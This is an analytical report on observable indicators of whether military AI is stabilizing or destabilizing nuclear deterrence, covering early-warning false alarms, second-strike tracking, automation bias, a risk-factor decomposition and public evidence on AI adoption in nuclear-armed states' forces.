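# Observable Indicators of Whether AI Is Stabilizing or Destabilizing Nuclear Deterrence

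## What stability means and what an indicator must show

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All nine are modernizing their nuclear forces and investing in military artificial intelligence, according to Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer (2025), in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Researchers disagree about how military AI will affect the risk of nuclear war. It might lower the risk, for example by giving leaders earlier and clearer warning of an attack. It might also raise the risk, by shortening the time leaders have to decide or by exposing the forces that a state relies on to retaliate.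 Direct evidence is scarce, so researchers rely on indirect signs, such as what states buy, how often their warning systems err, how they deploy their forces, and what people do in simulated crises.

### Stability, retaliation and launch

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first or to escalate. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, allows that states in a stable relationship may still fight if one of them deliberately goes to war over its core interests. Stability rules out a war that neither side wants but that starts because each is afraid to wait. Chernavskikh and Palayer define stability more narrowly, as the absence of any incentive to launch a first nuclear strike. The broader definition is more useful here because it also covers conventional fighting that might lead to nuclear use.

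Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns pressure to strike first during a confrontation. Two states can coexist peacefully for decades and still lack it. If each can destroy the other's missiles, neither has a reason to fire in calm periods, but in a crisis both may conclude that they will lose their missiles if they wait.

Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, removes that pressure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a secure second strike as the assurance of a retaliatory launch, intended to deter a first strike. An attacker who expects comparable damage in return gains nothing by going first. States protect this capability largely by moving their weapons around on submarines and truck-mounted launchers. Attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces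 and their command are called counterforce. Sethi (2026) explains in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* that a state that fears counterforce might work has a motive to keep its weapons on high alert even in peacetime, which carries its own risks.

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. It includes satellites that detect the hot gases of a missile launch, radars that detect missiles in flight, the officers who interpret the sensor data, the leader who decides, and the channels that carry the decision to the forces.

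A state that doubts whether its forces or its command would survive an attack can plan to launch before the attacking missiles land. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how the United States or Russia might launch by mistake, and it distinguishes two such postures by the evidence that leaders wait for. Under launch on warning, evidence from one kind of sensor, either satellite or radar, is enough. Under launch under attack, a second kind of sensor must confirm the first. Waiting for confirmation screens out more false alarms (indications of attack when there is none) but leaves less time to decide. In the model, the time available ranges from up to half an hour, for a missile fired from another continent, down to effectively zero, for one fired from a submarine close to the coast. Some authors use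 the two terms interchangeably.

A third option is to ride out the apparent attack and retaliate afterwards, but this appeals only to leaders who trust their second-strike capability. This is why so much of the debate about AI concerns submarines and mobile missiles.

### How AI could act in each direction

Attack warning is largely a problem of pattern recognition, which machine learning does well. Horowitz argues that software able to recognize a launch sooner could restore time lost to faster missiles. But nobody has a large collection of data from real nuclear attacks, so developers must train the software on simulated data, and it may fail in a situation that the simulation left out. An adversary or a third party might also hack or spoof it. Observers could tell whether the benefit outweighs these risks by tracking how many false alarms occur, how far up the chain of command they go,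 and how quickly operators clear them.

Detecting a threat sooner does not necessarily give leaders more time to think. Sethi accepts that AI could assemble an overview for leaders sooner and so leave them longer to decide, but she also expects the same speed to raise the tempo of a conflict and press them to decide faster. She draws a comparison with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy chose a naval blockade because it gave both sides time to find a political way out. If AI is shortening decisions, the signs should include launch postures that require quicker orders, less use of hotlines when talking would help, and, in exercises, faster or poorer choices by people with AI support than by people without it.

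Of the pathways, tracking bears most directly on second-strike capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says AI could undermine mutual deterrence by, among other things, making warheads, intercontinental missiles and submarines easier to locate. Drones could watch mobile launchers, sensors at narrow sea passages could detect passing submarines, and software could merge the data in near-real time. Horowitz explains why such tracking would be hard to achieve and to use in an attack. An attacker who locates a launcher must still send its position to a weapon, and the launcher may have moved by the time the weapon arrives. A disarming attack would have to find and hit all the launchers at once, across a large country, against an opponent trying to hide them. Small underwater drones have little power and poor communications, and tracking submarines would take a very large number of sensors.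 These are good objections, but they depend on batteries, communications and the speed of weapons as well as on algorithms, and Horowitz concedes that the danger would grow if all of these advanced faster than most experts assume.

A state may also react to a capability that its opponent does not yet have. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, argue that an adversary's investment in AI, even outside the nuclear field, could make a state fear for its future second-strike capability. Indicators should therefore cover both demonstrated tracking of submarines or mobile missiles and signs of lost confidence, such as higher alert, wider dispersal or unusual new weapons. These signs can appear without any such tracking. Sethi gives Russia's Poseidon, an autonomous nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, as an example of a countermeasure.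 Boulanin and colleagues suggest that AI could also be stabilizing if a weaker power used it to improve its nuclear forces and restore mutual vulnerability, whereas the same improvement by a dominant power would make the weaker side less secure.

AI could affect nuclear deterrence even if it is not used in nuclear forces. If it speeds up conventional war, Horowitz writes, a state may fear losing too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning, or pre-delegation, which gives commanders advance authority to launch. But he also argues that war plans already allow for conventional defeat under time pressure, though he acknowledges that this is less reassuring where nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. Chernavskikh and Palayer point to American early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and to Russia's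 Iskander launcher, whose missiles can carry either kind of warhead. An AI-assisted attack on a shared system could look to its owner like the start of a nuclear strike. Signs of trouble would include changes in launch doctrine and wargames in which players with faster conventional systems reach the nuclear threshold more often.

The last main pathway is automation bias, the human tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for its errors. Several governments have promised to keep a human in the loop, meaning that people will make the decisions that lead to nuclear use, but those people can still defer to a machine. Horowitz cites experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when fully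 reliable indicators contradicted it. However, tired and undertrained people also make mistakes without automation, and militaries can train operators to resist the bias. Researchers can measure the bias in experiments by planting errors in the aid's output and counting how many the participants catch.

### The net effect and the missing comparison

The net effect of AI on nuclear risk is the total risk across all pathways with AI, minus the total risk there would have been without it. Nobody can observe the risk without AI. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues thought it was too early to determine the net effect. Six years later, Horowitz reached much the same judgment, writing that "we lack the evidence to make an empirical assessment" because the integration of AI into the nuclear domain is at too early a stage.

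The missing comparison is also why a rise in tension is not by itself evidence about AI. Suppose two nuclear powers adopt AI over the same few years in which their relations worsen and their forces go on higher alert. Relations may have worsened for other reasons. In August 2019, for instance, the United States left the treaty that had banned intermediate-range missiles after years of deadlock over alleged Russian violations, a dispute that did not depend on AI. Boulanin and colleagues expect geopolitical tension, lack of communication and poor signaling of intentions to matter at least as much as AI technology in any escalation to nuclear use. Causation may even run the other way, since a government that feels threatened has more reason to buy military AI. A reading is evidence that AI is adding to the risk only to the extent that the reading is more likely if AI is doing so than if it is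 not.

Analysts cannot observe how the same events would have gone without AI, but they can compare one state before and after a change to its systems whose date is known, or compare states that adopted a technology with states that did not. These comparisons will stay weak because there are only nine nuclear-armed states and very few serious crises. Randomized experiments have a true control group, but their stakes are much lower than those of a real crisis.

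### When trust and performance diverge

AI's effect on stability may also change direction over time. Horowitz argues that optimists and pessimists could both be right about the same use of AI, at different times. His model tracks, over three stages, how well a technology works and how well its users think it works.

In the first stage, users trust the system more than its performance justifies and stop checking it. Horowitz's military example is the Patriot air-defense system in 2003, when misplaced confidence in its ability to tell friend from foe led to fatal attacks on friendly forces. He thinks the danger to strategic stability is greatest at this stage, provided militaries are enthusiastic enough to field the system. In the second stage, users trust the system too little. The technology keeps improving, but disappointment or accidents have made people wary, much as leading Union generals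 in the American Civil War kept using muzzle-loading rifles when better designs were already mature. An officer at this stage might ignore software that has correctly identified a warning as false. In the third stage, calibration, users have learned from experience to trust the system as much as its performance justifies.

The harm in the second stage is mostly a missed benefit. Compared with a world without AI, a good system that nobody trusts changes little, unless the military has already retired the older system or cut the staff that it was meant to supplement. On that reading, the net effect would start as harmful, move towards zero and then become beneficial. Horowitz calls the model notional, notes that some technologies never go through a hype cycle, and allows that an early accident could set adoption back. He also thinks that a little excess distrust might be a useful hedge in missile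 warning. In his view, how much risk a state accepts along the way should depend on how confident it is in its second-strike capability.

Operators of nuclear warning systems have difficulty calibrating their trust in them. They can learn from experience how often a system raises a false alarm, but they have no real attacks from which to learn how often it would miss one. Frequent software updates make calibration harder, since experience with last year's version is a poor guide to this year's. Anyone collecting evidence therefore needs to measure trust and performance separately, and a bad record in a system's first years does not establish what its later record will be.

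### Splitting the yearly risk into factors

Waiting to see whether a nuclear war happens reveals little about AI's effect on deterrence, because a decade without one is likely even if AI makes war much more probable. If the risk is 1 percent a year, the chance of ten years without nuclear war is about 90 percent. If AI doubles the risk to 2 percent a year, the chance is still about 82 percent.

Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* gets around this by studying partial failures, a method borrowed from engineering. Before the supersonic airliner Concorde crashed in 2000, it had never had a fatal accident. But its tires had been failing at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. The 2000 crash began with the same two steps. Near misses give the same kind of information about deterrence.

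Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, divided the path to war into four steps: an event that might start a crisis, the crisis itself, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and full-scale war. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes the general method, in which the probability of a scenario is a chain of conditional probabilities. For judging the effect of AI, three factors will do:

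yearly risk ≈ C × M × L

C is the number of crises per year. M is the chance that a crisis produces a reason to launch, whether genuine, such as a conventional strike that is destroying a state's nuclear forces, or mistaken, such as a false alarm. L is the chance that leaders then launch. The net effect of AI is C₁M₁L₁ − C₀M₀L₀, where the subscript 1 marks the world with AI and 0 the world without it.

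Looking at only one part of the risk can mislead. Barrett and colleagues take one US-Russian crisis in fifty years as their most likely value, so C is 0.02. Let M be 0.5 and L be 0.2, which are invented values. The yearly risk is then 0.002, or one in five hundred. Now suppose AI halves M through better warning and doubles L by rushing leaders. The risk is 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.4, which is still 0.002. An observer who looked only at false alarms would conclude that AI had lowered the risk, and one who looked only at launch decisions would conclude that AI had raised it. If a territorial dispute also doubles the number of crises, the risk doubles to 0.004, but none of the increase is due to AI.

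The formula leaves out the chance that leaders might launch by mistake in a calm period. In the model of Barrett and colleagues, such periods account for about half of the risk of a mistaken launch, so a complete account needs a second term for them. The formula also leaves out how the factors influence one another. Forces on high alert may be quicker to fire, and they also give the other side more reason to expect an attack, so one change of posture can raise both L and M.

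The real values are very uncertain. Hellman puts the total risk of a major nuclear war on the order of 1 percent a year. Barrett and colleagues, who counted only launches in response to mistaken indications of attack, obtained a 90 percent range from 0.0002 to 0.07 a year, a 350-fold difference. An AI effect that doubled or halved the risk would be too small to distinguish within that range. There is also no official baseline. A paper from RAND, the American research organization, found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. The decomposition is therefore more useful for sorting evidence than for estimating the total risk.

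| Indicator | Factor it informs | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| AI adoption in and around nuclear forces | None directly | Locates where M and L could change |
| False alarms | M | Mistaken reasons to launch |
| Alert levels and launch postures | L, and M for the opponent | Time and evidence before a launch; how threatening forces look |
| Hotlines and other crisis communication | C and M | Whether incidents grow into crises, and whether misreadings last |
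| Agreements | M and L, if states comply | Limits on dangerous uses of AI |
| Wargames and experiments with people | L, and part of M | Choices under pressure, errors caught or missed |
| Crises simulated with language models | Part of M and L | Advice that leaders might receive |
| Expert forecasts | The whole product | Judgment about all pathways together |

### Four tests for an indicator

1. Does it track risk? The reading should move when the chance of nuclear war moves, and in a known direction. Hotline calls are an awkward case, because they could increase when crises multiply and also when governments get better at handling them.
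2. Can outsiders see it? Governments publish doctrines and sign declarations. They are much less open about their warning software and how it performs.
3. Can a change be attributed to AI? New missiles, new leaders and broken treaties alter alert levels too. Attribution is easiest when a researcher decides who receives AI support and who does not.
4. What is its reaction time, meaning the time from a real change in risk to the point at which the indicator shows it to an outside observer? It can be very long. During the Cuban missile crisis American destroyers forced Soviet submarines to the surface without knowing that they carried nuclear torpedoes, and Hellman notes that Americans learned of the torpedoes only forty years later.

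Few indicators do well on all four criteria. Public pledges of human control are easy to observe and date, but Sethi, who wants more of them, acknowledges that nobody can verify them. A complete log of false alarms that recorded which software was running each time would measure the risk much more directly, but nuclear-armed states have strong reasons to keep such a log secret.

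## How far AI has entered nuclear command and the forces around it

Analysts need to know where and when a state adopted AI to judge whether it caused a later change in false alarms or alert levels. Suppose a country's false alarms fall by a third over five years. Machine learning might be the reason, but so might a new radar, better training or fewer missile tests nearby. An analyst cannot attribute the change to AI without knowing which warning centers installed the software, and when. Knowing where a state uses AI does not by itself show whether nuclear war has become more or less likely, since AI can raise or lower the risk.

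Militaries have used AI techniques in NC3 since the Cold War, as Saltini explains in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023), a study for the European Leadership Network, a research organization. These early systems follow rules that programmers wrote in advance, so they work well on predictable inputs and poorly on unexpected ones. Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, extracts patterns from large amounts of data, and even its developers struggle to explain how it arrives at a given output. The claim that AI is already part of NC3 may be true only of the older, rule-based systems, so an inventory has to record the type of software as well as the place and date.

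### Four places to look

AI in early warning helps detect launches and tell missiles from other objects. It affects M, the chance that a crisis produces a reason to launch, because it can create or prevent mistaken warnings. Decision-support software summarizes intelligence, compares options or drafts plans for commanders and leaders. It mainly affects L, the chance that leaders launch once they have such a reason.

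Maintenance and cyber defense keep missiles, bombers and communication links working and keep intruders out. A failure in either could be serious, but software that predicts when a part will wear out does not change what leaders see or how long they have to decide. An inventory limited to NC3 would miss conventional systems that can threaten another state's second-strike capability, such as satellites that pick out ships or underwater drones that search for submarines.

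### From a request to a working system

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to merge video, satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, says the software must display data within five seconds of receiving them, and preferably within two. It also calls for alerts with confidence scores, which could go to human analysts or feed "automated workflows".

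The request is good evidence of what the Pentagon wants and lacks, since DIU concedes that existing tools struggle to distinguish objects that are close together. It does not show that any warning center uses such software. Companies had until September 24 to reply. The project's purpose is also somewhat uncertain. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) treats it as help for missile defense crews, who must decide quickly where to use scarce interceptors in wars like those involving Ukraine and Iran.

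A request can affect nuclear risk only after it has led to a contract, a prototype, tests and installation, and only if operators then rely on the output. Projects fail at every step. A contract may pay for research, for a trial at one site or for a license that nobody uses. Even installed software changes little if officers ignore it, as they do in the distrustful stage of Horowitz's model.

### The United States

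American practice is the best documented. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) surveys official documents, technical journals, and press and industry reports from the three countries, and finds by far the most official material in the United States.

American early-warning systems partly automate the detection and tracking of missiles, but people still interpret the data, according to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. She also reports that in 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks. The software would assess whether an object was likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. If the Space Force has since fielded it, the date would be very useful for studying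 false alarms, but a report that it was in development in 2024 does not provide that date.

The main evidence on decision support is testimony. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs American nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command "will use" AI to speed up human decisions. He spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting it in nuclear systems, and repeated the American commitment to a human in the loop. The future tense and the mention of a gap suggest that the command had adopted little by then. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has been less specific. He told a House panel in March 2026 that AI was among the technologies changing the character of war (The Washington Times, 2026). Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies* reports that the command has also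 invited companies and universities to join an "NC3 Innovation Alliance", but inviting them to collaborate on research is even further from fielding than DIU's request.

In June 2026, the defense analysts Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They added that nuclear projects were continuing, such as work on the cybersecurity of NC3. Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control on the National Security Council, described similar priorities in the previous administration. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he recalled nuclear specialists asking why they should discuss AI when they had so many other problems, such as deciding how many weapons the country needed.

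*The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a New Republic article written after the US-Israeli bombing of Iran, gives a more alarmed account. Drawing on government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements, it argues that the AI used to find targets in Iran is on its way into the nuclear arsenal. Its main concern is "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop a missile before it leaves the ground. It reports that AI is increasingly part of the systems that predict a launch and identify what to disable to prevent it.

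The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Scharre and Depp describe how the Pentagon ranks its nuclear projects, but they also place intelligence analysis near the top of its general priorities, and left-of-launch operations need that kind of work. The military could therefore acquire better tools for finding an opponent's missiles without starting any project it calls nuclear. A low priority for NC3 is mildly reassuring about American warning and launch decisions, but it is little evidence of how much American conventional forces threaten other countries. The war with Iran does not settle that question either, since Iran has no nuclear weapons.

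AI in maintenance and weapons research is much easier to document. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, released a strategy in March 2024 for using AI in warhead design, manufacturing, inspection and monitoring. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models, partly for work on nuclear weapons security. Drones collect data on the surface of B-52 bombers to speed up maintenance. The Air Force has also asked for a single AI interface for maintenance data on its Minuteman III missiles. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* describes that data as scattered over 60 disconnected systems. The missile itself is older technology. Saalman notes that its guidance system does not learn or adapt as an AI system would, and she found no explicit mention of AI on the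 submarine-launched Trident II.

### China

China publishes principles more readily than operational details. A government white paper from November 2025 described efforts to build up early warning, command and control, and rapid response, but Saalman finds that most information about how the system works still comes from other sources. Analysts believe China is fielding a layered network of radars and warning satellites. Saalman reasons that AI would help its operators sift the data, which is plausible but only an inference.

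There is some direct evidence of Chinese research on AI for detection. The China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, began work in 2015 on recognizing targets with deep learning and combining data from several radars. The Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on predicting the course of hypersonic missiles. For decision support, China's ground forces have contracted 4Paradigm, which advertises an automated decision-making platform. Military researchers have connected an experimental system to two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human opponents, and the armed forces use the DeepSeek model for non-combat support. Nobody has shown that any of this software is used in the nuclear chain of command, which probably runs directly from the Central Military Commission to the launch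 units.

The evidence is firmer for conventional systems. In 2022 China equipped its Jilin-1 commercial observation satellite with AI that reportedly identified small objects with 95 percent precision, and another AI-equipped Chinese satellite tracked the American aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. An aircraft carrier is much easier to find than a submerged submarine or a truck under trees. But processing images on board shortens the delay between imaging a target and reporting it, and that delay is one of the obstacles to attacking mobile missiles.

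Claims that nuclear-capable weapons themselves use AI are weaker than they may look. Saalman's executive summary says that China "has integrated" precision guidance in the DF-26 missile and decision-making functions in the H-6N and H-20 bombers. Her detailed account is more cautious. It says that AI pattern recognition "would" improve the DF-26's ability to hit moving ships, and that the bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion". The detailed account is more reliable. An analyst who counted systems from the summary would record AI as fielded when the evidence shows only that it might be.

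### Russia, the United Kingdom and France

Saltini found little public information on AI in nuclear forces outside the United States. To fill the gap, the European Leadership Network commissioned reviews of the Chinese, French, Russian and British literature and held confidential discussions with experts from those four countries and the United States. Saltini concluded that all five states see value in AI for situational awareness, early detection of threats and decision support. This conclusion is evidence of interest in AI, but it includes no specific systems, locations or dates.

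Most of what Russia, Britain and France have made public about AI concerns general ambitions. Russia associates AI with its global standing and sovereignty, Britain wants technological superiority, and France wants to avoid depending on others. Russia also has Perimeter, an automatic retaliation system inherited from the Cold War, but it is evidence of older automation rather than deep learning. Saltini's study dates from November 2023, and language models have improved so much since then that it is a poor guide to what the three states may now be testing.

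### India, Pakistan and North Korea

Indian officials often discuss military AI but hardly ever discuss its connection to nuclear weapons. A Defense Ministry task force mentioned nuclear warfare among its subjects in 2018 but gave no specifics, and a long official report on military AI in July 2022 did not contain the word "nuclear". Saalman, who has interviewed Indian envoys to the United Nations, describes a concerted refusal to discuss the connection.

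In the most concrete statement, the director of India's missile laboratory said in February 2025 that it was using AI to streamline production, including that of the nuclear-capable Agni missiles. Saalman also reports an AI image processor on India's Rafale fighters, which can carry nuclear weapons. She infers that India's older Mirage 2000s may have some AI because France has upgraded its own, but India may not have bought the same equipment. Indian developers are also working on underwater drones that could monitor nuclear vessels.

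Neither Saalman nor Saltini covers Pakistan or North Korea. Chernavskikh and Palayer list both among the nine nuclear-armed states investing in military AI, but that statement is too general to show that either uses AI software in any of the four areas. The two countries' entries are empty because nobody has published a good inventory, so analysts should not treat either one as a comparison case "without AI".

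### How the evidence can mislead

Contracts identify dates, buyers and sellers, but they are easy to misread. In November 2020 a Chinese military unit reportedly bought an AI-based "early warning" platform that warned of cyberattacks, not missiles. In July of that year the Chinese navy hired StarTest Marine to map the ocean. The company also sells a side-scanning underwater drone that could help to find submarines, but the mapping contract does not prove that the navy bought it for that purpose. Many of the Chinese contracts Saalman cites come from a single 2021 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which covered purchases made in 2020. They show what some units ordered six years ago, but reveal little about what those units use now.

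Technical journals show what researchers are thinking about, often years before a military could field anything. But Chinese authors write a great deal about American systems, so an article on AI in missile warning may describe an American program. In both China and India, much of the official writing on AI and nuclear technology is about power stations. Some of that work, such as simulation and predicting equipment failures, could have military uses, but counting articles would greatly exaggerate the military effort.

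Officials who testify know far more than outside observers, but they have budgets to defend and secrets to keep. Their lists can mislead even when every item is true. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*, an account of a 2026 speech by Correll, mentions modernizing NC3 and integrating AI in the same sentence, so a hurried reader could conclude that AI is being integrated into NC3. A government's silence is also hard to interpret. India's silence may reflect policy rather than a lack of projects, and some references to nuclear matters in reports from its AI summits have disappeared from the internet.

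Budget lines give dates and amounts, but they may not mention AI when it is one component of a radar or a communications terminal. Program managers also have a motive to label ordinary software as AI, because AI attracts funding. A budget request is only a plan, and the legislature may cut it.

A law requiring a government to disclose AI in its nuclear forces would be more informative, because a report that listed no AI would then be evidence that there was none. Even so, the details might go into a classified annex, and the law's value would depend on how it defined AI and which functions it covered. Bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023, for example, would have banned spending on nuclear launches by autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. A disclosure law with the same scope would leave out warning and planning software. Congress also requires an annual Pentagon report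 on the Chinese military, but that report is a US estimate rather than a disclosure by China.

### What a before-and-after comparison would need

A useful comparison requires a dated introduction, a stable record from before it, and a comparable system that did not receive AI. Suppose two radar sites each report 60 false tracks a year. Site A installs new software and its total falls to 30. Site B does not, but its total falls to 45 because both sites have started to receive better satellite data. The estimated effect of the software is the change at A minus the change at B:

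(30 − 60) − (45 − 60) = −15

The numbers are invented to show why B matters. Looking at A alone, an analyst would credit the software with removing 30 false tracks a year, twice the estimated effect. The estimate assumes that, without the software, A would have changed by the same amount as B. That assumption fails if commanders install new software where the problem is worst, because a site that has had an unusually bad year tends to improve the next year anyway. An analyst would then mistake that improvement for an effect of the software.

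It takes a long record to tell whether AI has changed the rate of rare events. If serious false alarms occur four times a year and AI halves the rate, there would typically be 20 in the five years before its adoption and 10 in the five years after. Even if the rate had not changed, 30 alarms would split at least that unevenly about one time in ten. A change in routine false tracks, which are less dangerous but more frequent, would be detectable sooner.

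A stable record of how warning systems performed before AI is hard to find. If China is adding radars, satellites and AI to its warning network over the same years, there is no settled period before AI to compare with later results. American radars have a longer history, but their operators also replace hardware and update software.

A better method is to run the old and new software on the same sensor data and compare their outputs. This requires no second site, and conditions cannot change between the two measurements. The Pentagon may get this kind of evidence. According to Military Times, companies answering DIU's request should demonstrate improvements in speed and accuracy over existing systems, and DIU also wants several years of data stored for later analysis. The results would measure the software's performance but not how much officers trust it, and the Pentagon would have good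 reasons to classify them.

A state can react to a capability before it exists, so the date an AI system was installed may not explain when an opponent changed its alert level. In 2018, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing were already writing that AI-assisted reconnaissance had increased Chinese and Russian concern about American tracking of mobile launchers. Studies of nuclear postures should therefore record when a state came to believe its opponent had a capability, as well as when the system was installed.

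### How long fielding could stay hidden

No study appears to have measured how long it usually takes the public to learn that AI has been fielded in a nuclear system. Two Chinese cases give a rough idea of the delay for less secret activities. The missile maker's work on deep learning began in 2015, and the newspaper article Saalman cites for it appeared about three years later, in April 2018. The Chinese military purchases of 2020 reached English-language readers in the 2021 study, about a year later.

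Those cases concern research and purchasing. For American maintenance tools and conventional systems, a reasonable guess for the delay before public disclosure is one to three years, though many become public before they work. For warning and decision software inside NC3, five to ten years seems more likely, and longer in states that publish less. Some uses may never become public. These ranges are judgments rather than measurements, and a leak or an accident could shorten any of the delays.

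It is safer to estimate when a system entered service as a range of years than as a single date. The first press report is usually too early, because reporters often cover requests and prototypes, and official confirmation comes too late. If the military fielded DIU's software in 2028 but officials confirmed it only in 2033, an outside observer in the meantime would know only that it could have entered service at any point after 2026. If false alarms fell in 2030, the observer could not tell whether they fell before or after the software was fielded.

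## False alarms in early-warning systems

Observers can use the date a warning center installed AI only if they also know how often the center's warnings are wrong. The United States released yearly counts of its warning conferences for 1977 to 1983. These counts predate deep learning, so they cannot show how AI affects false alarms, but they do show how much the yearly count can change without AI and why a lower count is not always an improvement.

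### From a sensor reading to the president

Senators Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) describes how the system worked at the time. Four command posts watched for an attack. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, analyzed the data. Strategic Air Command (SAC), in Nebraska, ran the nuclear bombers. The other two were the Pentagon's command center and its backup in Maryland. Satellites and the main radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which passed on its results.

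The procedure began with a missile display conference, in which duty officers at the command posts compared what they saw. Satellites scanned for heat resembling the exhaust of a known Soviet missile, but natural events can produce similar readings. Less sensitive sensors would have produced fewer false alarms but might have missed a launch. Officers at NORAD called the radar sites and checked for solar activity, objects already in orbit and news of planned missile tests. NORAD's commander then judged whether there was a threat.

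If there might be a threat, the next stage was a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and started precautions to help forces survive, such as preparing bombers for takeoff. The last stage was a missile attack conference, which brought in the president, who alone could decide to retaliate.

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, estimated how long a US president would have to decide how to respond to a missile warning. A missile from the Soviet Union would arrive in 25 to 30 minutes. Satellites would report it after about two minutes, and a radar would usually confirm it three to seven minutes later, leaving the president roughly 14 to 21 minutes. A missile from a submarine near the coast would arrive in 9 to 12 minutes, leaving the president three minutes at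 most and possibly none.

### What the published counts show

Marsh took these totals from an Air Force letter of February 1984:

| Year | Evaluations of a possible attack | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 255 | 0 |

The middle column counts missile display conferences about a possible attack on North America. It excludes the roughly 1,000 to 3,800 routine conferences held each year, for example after a sensor had moved. In *Appendix and Supplement*, the companion to their article on mistaken launches, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) say they know of no American missile attack conference ever being held.

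How many of these were false alarms depends on the definition. Some evaluations began when the Soviet Union test-fired a real missile. Sennott and Crissey, two analysts Marsh discusses, counted every evaluation as a false alarm, but Marsh counted only those that led to a threat assessment conference. For 1983, there were 255 false alarms by their definition and none by hers.

Sources also appear to disagree about the number of threat assessment conferences, but the total for 1979 and 1980 is almost certainly four. Hart and Goldwater list four in those years: October 3 and November 9, 1979, and March 15 and June 3, 1980. Marsh's table also has two in each year, and Barrett and colleagues write that there were either zero or two a year. Phillips's Harvard Crimson article, *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, lists five between January 1979 and June 1980. The extra one is on June 6, 1980,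 when NORAD reproduced the error of June 3 while looking for its cause. NORAD's talking paper from that July, the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, lists only a missile display conference for June 6.

NORAD seems to have stopped publishing its false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s. Marsh's table ends with 1983, and Barrett and colleagues wrote in 2013 that NORAD had chosen not to release the rates since the middle of that decade. They cite a 1988 article, which is reasonable evidence of when the releases stopped but cannot show whether NORAD released any rates in the next 25 years. The National Security Archive, a research organization that publishes declassified documents, has since obtained more material on individual alarms, but its collection *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* covers the same early period. Barrett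 and colleagues had no yearly counts for the Soviet Union or Russia, only incidents such as a mistaken satellite warning in 1983.

The number of evaluations rose almost sixfold in six years, from 43 to 255, while threat assessment conferences fell to zero. Marsh attributes the increase to more sensitive new sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and a change in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's criteria for calling a conference. None of these means that the warning system had become more likely to start a war. An observer would have thought the system was getting worse from the evaluations alone, but better from the threat assessment conferences alone.

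### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

Real objects triggered two of the four threat assessment conferences held in 1979 and 1980. In October 1979, a falling rocket body registered as a submarine-launched missile on a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one missile's projected path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memo published by the National Security Archive, the conference ended after five minutes, when it became clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

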